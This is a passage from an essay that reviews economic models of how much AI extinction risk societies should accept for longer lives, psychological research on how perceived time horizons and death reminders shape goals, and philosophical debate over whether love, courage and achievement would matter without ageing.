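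If extra years have diminishing value, as in Bostrom's typical case, the break-even risk for someone with 40 years left falls to 91% without discounting and to 21% at a 3% discount rate. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, although someone who valued all years equally would be indifferent to it.

### Growth, longer lives and the risk of extinction

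Some researchers apply this reasoning to AI, which could bring medicine that greatly lengthens life but could also kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how large a one-off risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI's benefits. In his model, the economy grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. One percent of people die each year without AI, and in some versions AI halves that rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These figures are assumptions that illustrate the trade-off, not forecasts.

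How much risk is reasonable depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing has an upper limit.

| Value of γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
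|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones prefers the lower two rows, partly because a γ of 1 or below implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. With γ at 2, unlimited consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1% if people live no longer than before. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so halving the death rate matters far more than getting richer.

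Most of that effect comes from the formula for the value of a future. Jones discounts at 1% a year after an allowance for births, so halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%. That makes the future a third more valuable and justifies a 25% risk even with no extra growth.

Jones's society must choose between AI now and no AI at all. He acknowledges that waiting for safety research to lower the risk might be better. Bostrom's paper examines that option.

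### When people alive today would want superintelligence

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to dangerous surgery for a heart patient. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation she will die anyway.

People worldwide have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once would therefore raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how much the resulting medicine would extend life. If people gained only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

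Waiting could make the launch safer, but people would keep dying in the meantime. Let *m₀* be the yearly hazard now, *m₁* the hazard after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. If life afterwards is longer but no better, Bostrom's equations imply that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r)

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. Without discounting, today's population should wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32%. At a 3% discount rate, it should wait about 15 years and launch at 23%, because the centuries it hopes to gain count for less.

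Suppose people had already stopped ageing and had a 0.1% chance of dying each year. Without discounting, they should wait about 88 years, until the extinction risk had fallen to roughly 0.5%, even if they had exactly the same values as people today. A willingness to accept a one-in-three risk of extinction would then be a clear case of reasoned dependence on mortality, and it should disappear once people had another way to live long.

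A cure can have this effect before it arrives. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that deaths from ageing will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then expose them to less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

The best launch date also differs between people alive at the same time. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long, so on these assumptions they should prefer an earlier launch. An old woman might still want a delay to protect her grandchildren, and they might want an earlier launch so that she benefits. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

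People could also have reason to hurry if life after the launch would be much better, not just longer. Even people who never died might then want the launch fairly soon, and impatience could make the best launch date earlier instead of later. Bostrom also expects safety work to progress fastest once researchers can study a finished system. In his later models, the best plan is therefore often to develop that system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He says the models do not by themselves justify any particular policy.

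Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), replies that the calculation leaves out much of what people want. He guesses, without survey data, that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Such a refusal can make sense. In the treatment example, a woman with 40 years left who discounted future years by 10% would be right to refuse a 1% risk.

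Häggström also objects that Bostrom never discusses consent. Unlike a patient who chooses surgery for herself, whoever launches a superintelligence makes the choice for everyone. Häggström would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. This is a strong objection to the idea that a break-even risk makes a launch permissible, since a gamble can raise average life expectancy and still wrong the people who never agreed to it.

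The models also leave out how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that his risk of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so a 30% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 30% of people. Hardly anyone would let a government kill three people in ten so that the rest could live for centuries. That policy would at least leave survivors, so it is hard to see why a 30% risk of killing everyone should be more acceptable.

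### Whether the case for delay needs future people

Concern for future people can justify a much longer delay than the interests of people alive today can. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, about 71% of the present population would die before the launch if it were delayed by 50 years. But if humanity could otherwise last a million years, 50 years is only 0.005% of that time. Someone who gave every future life equal weight could accept the delay even if it lowered the risk of extinction by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

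*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole should.

The argument for delay assumes that human extinction would destroy most of the future's value. Someone who counts all welfare equally would need a further reason to believe this, because AI systems might replace humans and have good lives. She might doubt that the systems could feel anything, or expect them to build a world with little of value.

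Jones also finds that giving future generations more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. Suppose AI brings unlimited consumption and γ is 2. If AI doesn't lengthen life, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. This result assumes that AI must be launched now or never. If a safer launch is possible later, future generations can have the longer lives without anyone taking today's risk.

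We can justify a shorter delay, or a large effort to make AI safer, without counting future people. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1% and that spending could in principle remove half of it. People who cared only about themselves should then spend 15.8% of national income each year on reducing the risk. If the risk were 0.5%, they should spend 8.3%. In most of the cases he tried, the best amount to spend was at least 1% of national income, though it could be zero if the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

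In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but notes that Jones does not say who would pay. Jones's estimates also depend on how effectively the spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

### Risks that everyone shares

A person who cares about her descendants has more to lose from human extinction than from her own death alone, while the two are the same loss to someone who cares only about herself. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models both risks, with *m* as the yearly chance of dying individually and *M* as the yearly chance that everyone dies. A selfish person discounts the future by roughly *m* + *M*. Someone who values her family's future as much as her own can save for her children, who will enjoy the money if she dies. If the family stays the same size, *m* drops out and she discounts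 only by *M*, because extinction would kill her children too.

With an individual risk of 1% and an extinction risk of 0.2%, the selfish person discounts the future by about 1.2% a year and the devoted parent by 0.2%. Halving the individual risk would make the selfish person more patient, but not the parent. Natural selection favors a discount rate between these two, because a child only partly replaces a parent's genes.

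Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to think extinction more likely should become more impatient, and therefore less willing to invest in preventing it. They allow an exception if people believe a particular measure would work. That exception is broad, because people rarely pay for protection they expect to fail.

Suppose a selfish person's discounting and individual hazard add up to 1% a year. Removing an extinction risk of 0.2% a year would increase the value of her future by about 17 good years, while removing a risk of 2% would increase it by 67. She therefore has more reason to want a complete solution when the danger is greater. The paradox appears when a measure can remove only a small, fixed amount of risk. Cutting the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth 7.6 good years, but cutting it from 2% to 1.9% is worth only 1.1, because she will probably not survive long enough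 to benefit much.

Ending ageing would give selfish people a much larger stake in preventing extinction. If the woman of 30 ages, she can expect fifty more years, and an extinction risk of 0.1% a year takes away only about one of them. If she does not age, the same risk cuts her life expectancy from 2,500 years to about 700. But if she discounts future years by 3% a year, even that loss is worth only about one good year to her now.

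## Goals that shift when time seems short

A healthy woman of 75 and her granddaughter of 25 will both very probably live through the next year. But the grandmother knows she has fewer years left, and this may affect what she wants now.

Psychologists have two main theories about how awareness of an ending changes people's goals. Socioemotional selectivity theory explains the change by how much time people think they have left, while terror management theory explains it by their knowledge that they will die. People who didn't age would have far more time but would still expect to die. Socioemotional selectivity theory therefore predicts that they would want quite different company in later life than older people do now, but terror management theory gives little reason to think they would stop fearing death.

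### Old friends or new ones

The psychologist Laura Carstensen developed socioemotional selectivity theory in the early 1990s. Carstensen, Isaacowitz and Charles argue that people who see their time as open-ended give priority to learning, while people who see it as limited give priority to their feelings. People who expect a short future favour those they already love over strangers, who are more worth meeting when there is time for them to become useful or dear. Age matters mainly because older people usually have less time left. In *The Influence of a Sense of Time on Human Development*, Carstensen adds that the same shift appears when people move away, fall ill or live through a war.

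If this is right, an old person who gained a longer future should choose as younger people do. Fung, Carstensen and Lutz tested this in *Influence of Time on Social Preferences* (1999). They asked people to imagine having a free half-hour and to choose who to spend it with: a close relative, a new acquaintance who seemed to share their interests, or a writer whose book they had read. Older adults chose the relative more often than younger adults did. Other participants first imagined hearing from their doctor that a medical advance would give them 20 more years in fairly good health. Older adults in this group had a weaker preference for familiar company and answered much as younger adults did.

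This experiment comes closest to the news that the woman of 30 received. But the participants only imagined the news, and some may have given the answer they thought suited someone with a long future. In Malawi, people saw films and charts with good news about survival that was real, but this did not change what they expected for themselves.

People's choices could also change with the time they have left, even if they enjoy exactly the same things. Suppose an evening with her sister is always worth 10 units to a woman. An evening with a stranger is worth 4 units at first and one more each time they meet, until it reaches 14. If she has ten evenings left, spending them all with her sister is worth 100 units, and spending them all with the stranger is worth 85. If she has thirty, the totals are 300 and 365. The better choice changes although her tastes do not. Similarly, a worker need not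 become more patient to take a course that is worthwhile over 20 years but not over 10.

Carstensen's theory also implies that a short horizon changes how much people care about their feelings. The evidence for this is weaker. *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* (Chu and Carstensen, 2022) acknowledges several studies in which people who saw less time ahead were no happier and no more drawn to positive information, and some in which they were less happy. Researchers have also measured different things under the name "emotionally meaningful goals". *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood* (Fung and Fung, 2024) reviewed studies published since 1992 and found that the most common such goal was a preference for positive things over negative ones, which a person can have without caring much about close relationships.

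A short time horizon may also affect some rewards more than others. *Older Age Is Associated with Temporal Discounting of Time Use* (Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen, 2023) found that, among 120 people aged 22 to 96, older people discounted future uses of their time more steeply than younger people did, but did not discount money more steeply. A grandmother may therefore want to see her family this month instead of next year, but still be willing to wait for a payment.

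### Endings that people survive

Hong Kong passed from British to Chinese rule in July 1997, and many residents saw this as the end of an era. A year before the handover, Fung, Carstensen and Lutz found that older people there preferred familiar company more than younger people did, which is the usual pattern. Two months before the handover, younger people preferred familiar company too. A year after it, the age difference had returned. In a 1990 experiment, Fredrickson and Carstensen found that younger Americans also tended to prefer familiar company when they imagined soon moving across the country alone.

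Neither ending involved anyone's death, so death does not seem necessary for this preference. But both endings could have produced it through something other than a sense of limited time. Political uncertainty or the thought of leaving home might be enough to make people want their families near them.

The pandemic produced a similar pattern. Jiang and Carstensen (2023), in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, ran two studies at its peak in 2020 and found that people of all ages preferred emotionally meaningful company. In two more studies in 2021, once vaccines were available, the age difference had returned. Young adults had a low risk of dying from the virus, so reminders of death may have affected them more than the risk itself. But the preference in 2020 may also have come from the risk of catching the virus from strangers, or from many people having barely seen their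 families for months, and vaccines began to change all of these conditions at about the same time.

Tiredness is another possible explanation. *Time perspective and social preference in older and younger adults* describes one experiment with 101 younger adults and another with 42 younger and 39 older adults. Imagining a limited future made people prefer close partners to knowledgeable ones, but not when they were worn out from controlling themselves. In the second experiment, tired younger adults preferred close partners however much time they imagined having. So when younger people choose close partners in a crisis, the cause may be exhaustion rather than a sense of limited time.

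People can retire decades before they die. *Future Time Perspective in the Work Context* reviews studies of how much time people think they have left at work. It found that people who expected to have longer left were more interested in growth, and that workers' interest in practical goals declines with age because their time at work seems to be running out. The review is evidence that people lose interest in learning for a job before they retire, even if they expect to live many more years.

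Different endings cut off different things, though. A woman who is about to emigrate has little reason to get to know her neighbours, but good reason to learn a language and meet people in her new country. Death cuts off all of these. An ageless woman would still change jobs and move between cities, and she would probably still want to spend her last week in each place with old friends. But she would no longer have the shrinking future that gives people in their seventies less and less reason to start anything new. This would be a case of reasoned dependence, and she might go on making new friends at 75 or 300.

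### Fear of death and loyalty to a culture

In *Tales from the Crypt*, Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski base terror management theory on the anthropologist Ernest Becker's claim that self-esteem and shared beliefs about the world protect people from anxiety about death. This anxiety arises because people want to live but know they will die. Their culture may promise them literal immortality, such as an afterlife, or symbolic immortality through a nation, a faith or a body of work that will outlast them. People earn either kind of immortality by living up to their culture's standards, and self-esteem is their sense of how well they are doing so.

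It follows that people should defend their culture and self-esteem more strongly after a reminder of death. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death while others write about watching television or going to the dentist. Everyone then does an unrelated task before rating two essays, one that praises their country and one that criticizes it. *Hopelessly mortal* (Wisman and Heflick, 2015) cites a 2010 meta-analysis of more than 175 studies in which reminders of death reliably strengthened both kinds of defence. The effect appeared even when the comparison topic was unpleasant, such as pain, failure or exclusion. Supporters therefore concluded that death has an effect that other bad news and other endings do not share.

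Larger studies have since cast doubt on this. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tried to repeat a well-known 1994 experiment in which Americans who had written about their own death preferred the writer of a pro-American essay more strongly than other participants did. Twenty-one American laboratories tested more than 2,200 people. About half followed a procedure that the organizers had worked out with several of the original researchers, while the others designed their own from the published article. Neither group reproduced the effect. The main analysis, which kept 17 laboratories and 1,550 people, found an average difference of 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

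Three researchers, including Pyszczynski, replied that the organizers had departed from their registered plan, which the three read as requiring at least 40 people in each condition. When they kept only laboratories that met this standard, they found a significant effect. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, by Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, then analysed the data under 45 combinations of exclusion rules. With almost everyone included, the data fitted "no effect" about ten times better than a positive effect of the same size in every laboratory. Only two of the 45 combinations favoured an effect, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7, and both excluded more than half of the participants.

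At least one of the original researchers had also said they would not run the study then, because the laboratories were collecting data before and after the 2016 American election. In their account of the project, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff accept that the effect might appear only in certain political climates. But a response that disappears around an election is unlikely to be a universal defence against the knowledge of death, which people have all their lives.

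### How much of the literature survives

One failed replication cannot show whether hundreds of other experiments are sound. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) examined between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. Researchers had mostly published results that supported the theory, so a simple average exaggerates the effect, and the methods for correcting this gave conflicting answers. The paper concludes that some of the studies reflect real effects, but that many individual findings may be spurious. It advises anyone planning a replication to expect a correlation of 0.18.

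A correlation of that size corresponds to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations between two equal groups, more than twice the upper limit from Many Labs 4. The average study had about 28 people in each group. Even if the true difference were 0.37, a study that small would detect it just over a quarter of the time. Hundreds of published successes therefore imply that researchers either left many failures unpublished or chose the analyses that worked.

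A blog post about the same data, Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), is much harsher. It estimates that without selective reporting, only about 11% of the studies researchers ran, including unpublished ones, would have produced a significant result. The plausible range is 5% to 21%, and chance alone would produce 5%, so all of the positive findings could be false, although the data do not show that they are. Fifteen studies have results too strong for luck or selective reporting to explain, but mistakes or fraud could explain them.

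Reminders of death do at least make people think about it. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, analysed data from 3,447 students in 22 laboratories, who wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some then filled in word fragments such as COFF_ _, which could become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced 0.17 more death-related words on average, out of a possible six. The effect was strongest immediately after writing, although many terror management researchers had expected it to appear only after a delay. Rife and colleagues suggest that so small an increase may not change what people value.

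These experiments also test only part of the theory. The people who write about dental pain also know that they will die, so comparing them with people who have just written about death measures the effect of a reminder, not the effect of knowing about death for decades. The claim that writing about death for a few minutes makes people more patriotic has done badly in tests, but the broader claim that fear of death helps to explain religion and nationalism remains largely untested.

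### Promising people a longer life

A few researchers have tested whether people become less defensive when given reason to think they might survive death. In 2003 Dechesne and colleagues had people read an article that presented near-death experiences as scientific evidence for an afterlife, or one that explained them away. After a reminder of death, people who had read that life ends at death were more willing to believe a flattering description of their own personality, but those who had read the evidence for an afterlife were not. Dechesne and colleagues suggested that people who expect to survive death have less need of self-esteem to protect them from the fear of it.

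*No Atheists in Foxholes* (2012) extended the idea to people who reject an afterlife, and reported that evidence for an afterlife protected them too. But in *Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects* (2020), Vail, Soenke and colleagues reanalysed earlier data, found the results ambiguous, and ran new experiments. In one, 360 atheists read about either an afterlife or medicine that could extend life indefinitely. A reminder of death made those who had read about an afterlife defend their secular beliefs more strongly, but had no such effect on those who had read about the medicine.

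In an online study of 200 Americans, Wisman and Heflick told some participants that switching off a gene might soon greatly lengthen human life, and told the rest that this research could never do so. Participants then wrote about either death or the dentist and rated how hopeful they felt on a five-point scale. Among people with low self-esteem, writing about death lowered hope by about half a point in those told that the research could never lengthen life, and raised it by about the same amount in those told that it might. Among people with high self-esteem, the writing topic made little difference in either group.

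Wisman and Heflick call this a promise of immortality, but the text offered only a much longer life, which is what an end to ageing would bring. Their results suggest that some people might find the thought of death easier to bear if they had longer to live, even though they would still die. But they measured hope, and people can become more hopeful without changing what they value.

Vail and colleagues' result is more relevant to values, because it concerns how strongly people defend their beliefs. If it held up, a cure for ageing might make people less defensive about their culture. But that would follow only if reminders of death make people more defensive, which the larger replications make doubtful. People who didn't age might also fear death more than people do now, because they would have more to lose.

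### Why the last weeks seem precious

In *Death, Life, Scarcity, and Value* (2009), King, Hicks and Abdelkhalik proposed that reminders of death might make life seem more valuable, because people tend to value things more when they are scarce. In their experiments, people who had been thinking about death rated their lives as more meaningful than others did. The effect also ran in reverse, with thoughts of death coming more readily to people who had read a passage that put a high price on the human body. These results also come from brief prompts like those that have held up poorly in larger studies, so they need large replications before anyone relies on them.

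In *Looking to the Future to Appreciate the Present* (2008), Kurtz studied graduation, an ending that doesn't involve death. Over two weeks shortly before graduating, several dozen final-year students wrote about their time at university. Kurtz told some of them that they had only 1,200 hours left, and others that they had a tenth of a year, which sounded longer. Students who thought of graduation as close became happier and took part in more university activities. Both groups had the same amount of time left, so the difference came from how short it seemed.

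In a 2018 experiment, Layous, Kurtz and colleagues asked students to live for a month as if they would soon be moving away. Their well-being rose compared with that of students who only recorded their activities. This supports the earlier result, but it is not an independent replication because Kurtz worked on both studies.

This kind of savouring does not seem to require death. A student's last term is all that remains of her university life, whether she expects to live another 60 years or another 2,500, so an ageless student should still savour it. Some endings might become less final, because she could return to the same university in a century and study something else, though she could not be 21 again with the same friends. If people savour things because they can never repeat them, ageless people might care less about their last term of study but just as much about the friends they shared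 it with.

Parents could also still savour a child's first years, which would pass as quickly as they do now. But each summer would be a much smaller share of the summers an adult had left. A woman with 40 left uses up 2.5% of them each year, while a woman with 2,500 left uses up 0.04%. If a summer seems precious only because few remain, the second woman would need another reason to enjoy it. Students who enjoy their last few weeks more than usual are poor evidence about this, because nobody has ever had 2,500 summers to look forward to.

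### Leaving something behind

Interest in a legacy seems more closely tied to death. In *Better Later Than Never*, Pachana and Baumeister (2021) identify concern with one's legacy and the limited time left as main themes in how older people find meaning. Wade-Benzoni and Tost argue that people sometimes seek a kind of immortality by creating a legacy, and that this helps distinguish choices about future generations from other choices. The desire for a legacy could affect how people think about climate change or national debt, where much of the benefit or harm will come after they die.

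People usually give less to strangers in the future than to strangers now. *It's Only a Matter of Time* (Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2012) reports that thinking about death reverses this. In one experiment, participants could promise a charity part of a lottery prize they might win. Those who had not been thinking about death promised more if the charity helped people now than if it helped people in the future. Those who had just read about a death promised more if it helped people in the future. Wade-Benzoni and colleagues suggest that the reminder made people want to have a lasting effect on others. If so, awareness of death can make people more patient on behalf of others, although similar reminders have had no consistent effect on how long they will wait for their own money.

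Other experiments connect legacy with the fear of death. In *Leaving a legacy neutralizes negative effects of death anxiety on creativity* (2013), reminders of death made people less creative, unless creative work let them leave a legacy and other people valued that work. In *The Postself and Terror Management Theory*, Wojtkowiak and Rutjens found that when people first reflected on how others would remember them after they died, a reminder of death no longer brought death-related thoughts to mind. These results come from the same research tradition as the experiments on patriotism, and they need replications on the scale of Many Labs 4.

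Other endings can lead people to think about what they will leave behind. A headteacher about to retire may want the school to keep her reforms, and a departing president may start planning a library. The evidence that this happens generally is weaker than the evidence about learning. The review of time horizons at work also found inconsistent results for generativity, which means wanting to guide or help younger people.

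A longer life would weaken one reason for wanting a legacy, because a woman who expected to live another 2,500 years could look after her own work instead of hoping that others would. She could still die at any time, so she might write a will and train a successor, but with less urgency. She would also have a new reason to protect the distant future, since she would probably live in it. If she gave money to prevent a flood in 200 years, nobody could tell from the gift alone whether she wanted to protect future generations or herself.

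## Would love, courage and achievement still matter without death?

Most values that philosophers have tied to death depend on the possibility of loss, and people can lose a great deal without dying. A few do need death. Nobody can lay down her life for a friend if neither can die. But ending ageing would not remove even these values, because ageless people could still be killed.

Experiments cannot settle whether death is part of what makes love, courage and achievement matter, a relation called constitutive dependence. In a world without danger, people might still admire courage out of habit, but their admiration would have lost its point. Philosophers therefore describe a life without death and ask what someone living it would have reason to care about.

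### The woman who was 42 for 300 years

Bernard Williams opened the modern debate in 1973 with an essay about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for 300 years. She has become bored and indifferent to everything, so she stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams thought anyone who lived long enough would end up like her.

1. A person has reason to go on living only if she wants things that make life worth continuing. Wanting a tooth filled is not enough, because she wants that only if she is going to live anyway. Wanting to finish a book or see her children grow up can be enough. Williams called desires of this second kind *categorical*.
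2. A future is worth wanting only if the person living it is still her, and if that life fits the aims she has now.
3. To remain herself she must keep her character, and any character suits only a limited range of experiences.
4. A long enough life will use up that range.
5. She will then either be bored, with no categorical desires left, or have become someone whose life has nothing to do with her present aims.

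*Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene, 2017) points out that this argument applies to any life long enough to exhaust a character, even if it eventually ends, so it also covers ageless people. At the Swiss death rate, a woman who stopped ageing at 42 would have an 89% chance of reaching 342. If Elina's boredom were typical, most ageless people would live long enough to experience it.

The best-known reply disputes the fourth step. In *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994), the philosopher John Martin Fischer distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that she can has no reason to climb it again. But people return to music, sex, good food and prayer throughout their lives, and the pleasure comes back if they wait long enough between occasions. Two dinners a year with an old friend would add up to 5,000 in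 2,500 years, about as many as a couple living together eat in 14 years.

That comparison is reassuring about an ageless life, but it cannot show that any pleasure would last forever. Philosophers who imagine endless lives also tend to reach conclusions that match their temperaments. Thomas Nagel, for example, could not imagine becoming bored with life and wondered whether Williams was more easily bored.

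Other replies reject the third step, because people change a great deal and remain themselves. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, observes that people try to make their plans and commitments fit together only over a limited stretch of time, which moves forward as they get older. A woman of 50 has outgrown many of the projects she had at 15, and she cannot say what she will care about at 90. If she lived for thousands of years, she would keep changing in this way and would always have reasons that reached some decades ahead.

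Williams could answer with his second step, by asking why the woman of 30 should want to be alive in 2,000 years if that life will fit none of her present aims. Perhaps she has little reason to want it now, but that does not give her a reason to stop living at any particular age, since at each age she would have things to do next.

Greene adds that an experience feels stale only because a person remembers having it before. Someone who remembered the last century well and earlier ones hardly at all could eat at the same restaurant every 300 years and find it new each time. She would still be the same person on many theories of identity, because her memories in each period of her life would overlap with her memories in the next. She could also treat boredom medically. People who take drugs for depression do not become someone else, so Williams would have to show that treating boredom would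 make her someone else.

In the life that Greene describes, though, a person knows that she will one day forget the people she now loves. That would be a real loss even if no one died. It need not make her love worthless, since adults forget most of what their parents did for them as babies, and that care still mattered.

Williams identified a danger that some people would face in very long lives, but he did not show that everyone would. An ageless woman who became permanently bored could also choose to die, as Elina did.

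### Courage where nobody can die

In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), Martha Nussbaum was less concerned with how immortals would feel than with whether their activities would be worth anything. She wrote that removing mortality would "bring about the death of value as we know it". In her account, courage is a way of acting in the face of death. Moderation matters because excess can make people ill and eventually kill them. Justice and generosity deal with food and other things people need to stay alive. If children could survive without parents, and citizens without a city, their relationships would become optional and playful, like those of Homer's gods.

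In *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, Fischer (1999) replies that immortals could still suffer terrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from people they love, and that risking any of these would take courage.

In a world where fire could burn people but never kill them, a woman might still run into a burning house to carry out a stranger's child, knowing that if she fails, both of them may spend years in agony. She would be afraid, the danger would be real, and she would have a good reason to face it, so her act seems fully courageous. But she could not give her life for the child or save the child's life, so that kind of courage would disappear.

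Nussbaum had earlier allowed for courage without the risk of death. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*, she wrote, "There is no courage without the risk of death or of serious damage." The woman in the fire can count as courageous under this description because it includes the risk of serious damage.

People who did not age could still be killed, so even the courage to risk death would remain possible. Rescuers would have many more years to lose, so others might admire them more than people do now, or might consider more of them reckless.

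Fischer gives similar replies about the other values. Children who could not die would still need parents to protect them from injury and misery. People would still need a fair share of resources to live decently. A failed marriage would still hurt, perhaps for much longer. For achievement, he gives the example of a philosopher who wants to publish in a leading journal. Having for ever to try would not make a good paper easy to write, and she could be rejected any number of times. Colleagues might also expect more of her, and he imagines someone at a conference mocking her for having lived so long and published only once.

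Nussbaum later gave up her argument. In *Long Long Lives*, she attributes it to "Younger Martha" and calls it flawed, along with the argument of her former teacher, Williams. In a 2013 work quoted by Ferrero, she describes Homer's gods as beings "who can easily do anything they want any time they want", which suggests where her argument went wrong. That ease would explain why so little seems to be at stake for the gods, but an immortal being would not necessarily have it. An immortal who could be hurt, refused or defeated would have a good deal at stake.

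She now prefers an argument from the Roman poet Lucretius, which she says applies to indefinitely long lives as well as immortal ones. She probably means his point that the world would become too crowded if people kept being born and nobody died, which she already thought had merit in 1994. That would be a serious objection to ending ageing for everyone, but it gives no reason to think that love or courage would lose its point.

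### Stages of life and things to lose

Samuel Scheffler revived the case for death in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He argued that an endless life would hardly count as a life, because lives have stages, people can suffer losses, and time is short enough to make choices urgent.

Oskam and Buben (2026), in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, note that Scheffler considers only two possibilities, that a person dies or that she cannot die at all. Many people who hope to live indefinitely want neither. They want what the philosopher Stephen Cave calls "medical" immortality, which is close to an ageless life and leaves death possible. Fischer contrasts it with "true" immortality, which rules death out. John Danaher, in a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, finds much of Scheffler's case persuasive against true immortality but expects it to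 apply only partly to people who could still die.

Scheffler's argument about the stages of life starts from the fact that people judge success relative to age. Learning to read is an achievement for a five-year-old but not usually for an adult. He thinks these standards depend on a whole life with a beginning, a middle and an end.

Oskam and Buben answer with the French philosopher Henri Bergson's distinction between time as people measure it, like marks along a line, and time as they live it, which flows without a break. Life stages belong to measured time. A child becomes an adolescent gradually, through a process that began at birth. Immortals would live in the same continuous flow, and they could still divide their past into periods when they looked back. Oskam and Buben add that nobody experiences her own death, so nobody experiences her life as complete.

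This reply is weaker than it looks, because people plan their work around day and night even though one passes gradually into the other. A woman of 60 can also decide what to start by thinking about how long she has left, although she will never experience being dead. A better reply is that many stages of life do not need death at the end. Childhood would still come first in an endless life, and a person could be an apprentice and then a master in one trade after another. Ferrero sees nothing incoherent in wanting to remain a mature adult forever.

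Scheffler's argument about life stages is the only part of his case that applies almost as much to an ageless life as to an immortal one. Nobody would be physically old, and nobody could plan for middle age without knowing when the middle of their life would be. Some achievements would also be lost, since running a marathon at 80 would be no more remarkable than running one at 30.

Scheffler's argument about loss is that people understand ideas such as injury, harm, risk and danger largely through knowing that they can die at any moment and eventually will. Without these ideas, he argues, it is unclear what health or safety would mean.

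Ferrero gives three kinds of loss that have no such connection: pain, disappointment, and the loss of standing that comes with betrayal or neglect. A woman with a broken leg is in pain now, however long she will live. Oskam and Buben argue that immortals might have even more to fear, because an immortal who ruined her life might have to live with it forever, whereas death ends even a mortal's worst regrets. Ageless people could suffer all these losses and could also still die, so this part of Scheffler's case does not apply to them.

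### Choices that close other choices

Scheffler's argument about urgency is his strongest. Limited time forces people to decide what matters most to them, and he thinks that without this pressure they might not be guided by values at all. Immortals could do one thing now and another later, so an immortal existence would contain "effectively, no human decisions".

Ferrero replies that choices matter because opportunities are scarce, and that death is only one cause of that scarcity. Suppose a woman has job offers in two cities. If she goes to one, she will never have the friendships she would have made in the other, however long she lives. Ferrero calls this *structural scarcity*, which exists whenever a choice permanently closes off an option that nothing else can fully replace.

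Opportunities are abundant only if every option stays available, returns later or has a perfect substitute. Mistakes and delays must also do no lasting harm, and the person must have the time and ability to try everything in any order. A mortal can be in this position for a while. For example, someone with a week's holiday in a village with two pleasant walks need not worry about which to take first, even though the holiday will end. Choosing one thing can therefore mean losing another even without a time limit, and a time limit does not always have this effect.

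Some philosophers object that in infinite time everything eventually happens, so no chance could be lost for good. Ferrero replies that they assume this without arguing for it. Suppose two immortal friends lose touch. If they had a 10% chance of meeting again every century, they would certainly meet eventually. But if the chance started at 10% and halved every century as they moved further apart, they would have only about a 19% chance of ever meeting again. If they were ageless instead of immortal, one of them might die first, so even a steady 10% chance per century would give them only about a 57% chance of meeting again.

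Some missed chances never return. Oskam and Buben observe that nobody can become the world's greatest hot-dog eater once the contests have stopped. A woman who turned down the last place on the first voyage to Mars could go on a later one, but it would not be the first. Even if she were ageless or immortal, she would still have reason to decide carefully, and she might have centuries to regret a mistake. It is less clear that she would regret it for ever. If old memories fade, as they do in Greene's answer to boredom, regrets should fade too, so defenders of long lives cannot claim both that forgetting would keep the mind fresh and that losses would always hurt.

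Greene argues that impatience would also create urgency. Most people want good things soon, and living for ever would not stop them. An immortal who gave no weight to anything more than 1,000 years away would make much the same choices as a mortal with 1,000 years to live. Greene also cites the philosopher Niko Kolodny's observation that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning new skills, though they hardly understand that they will die.

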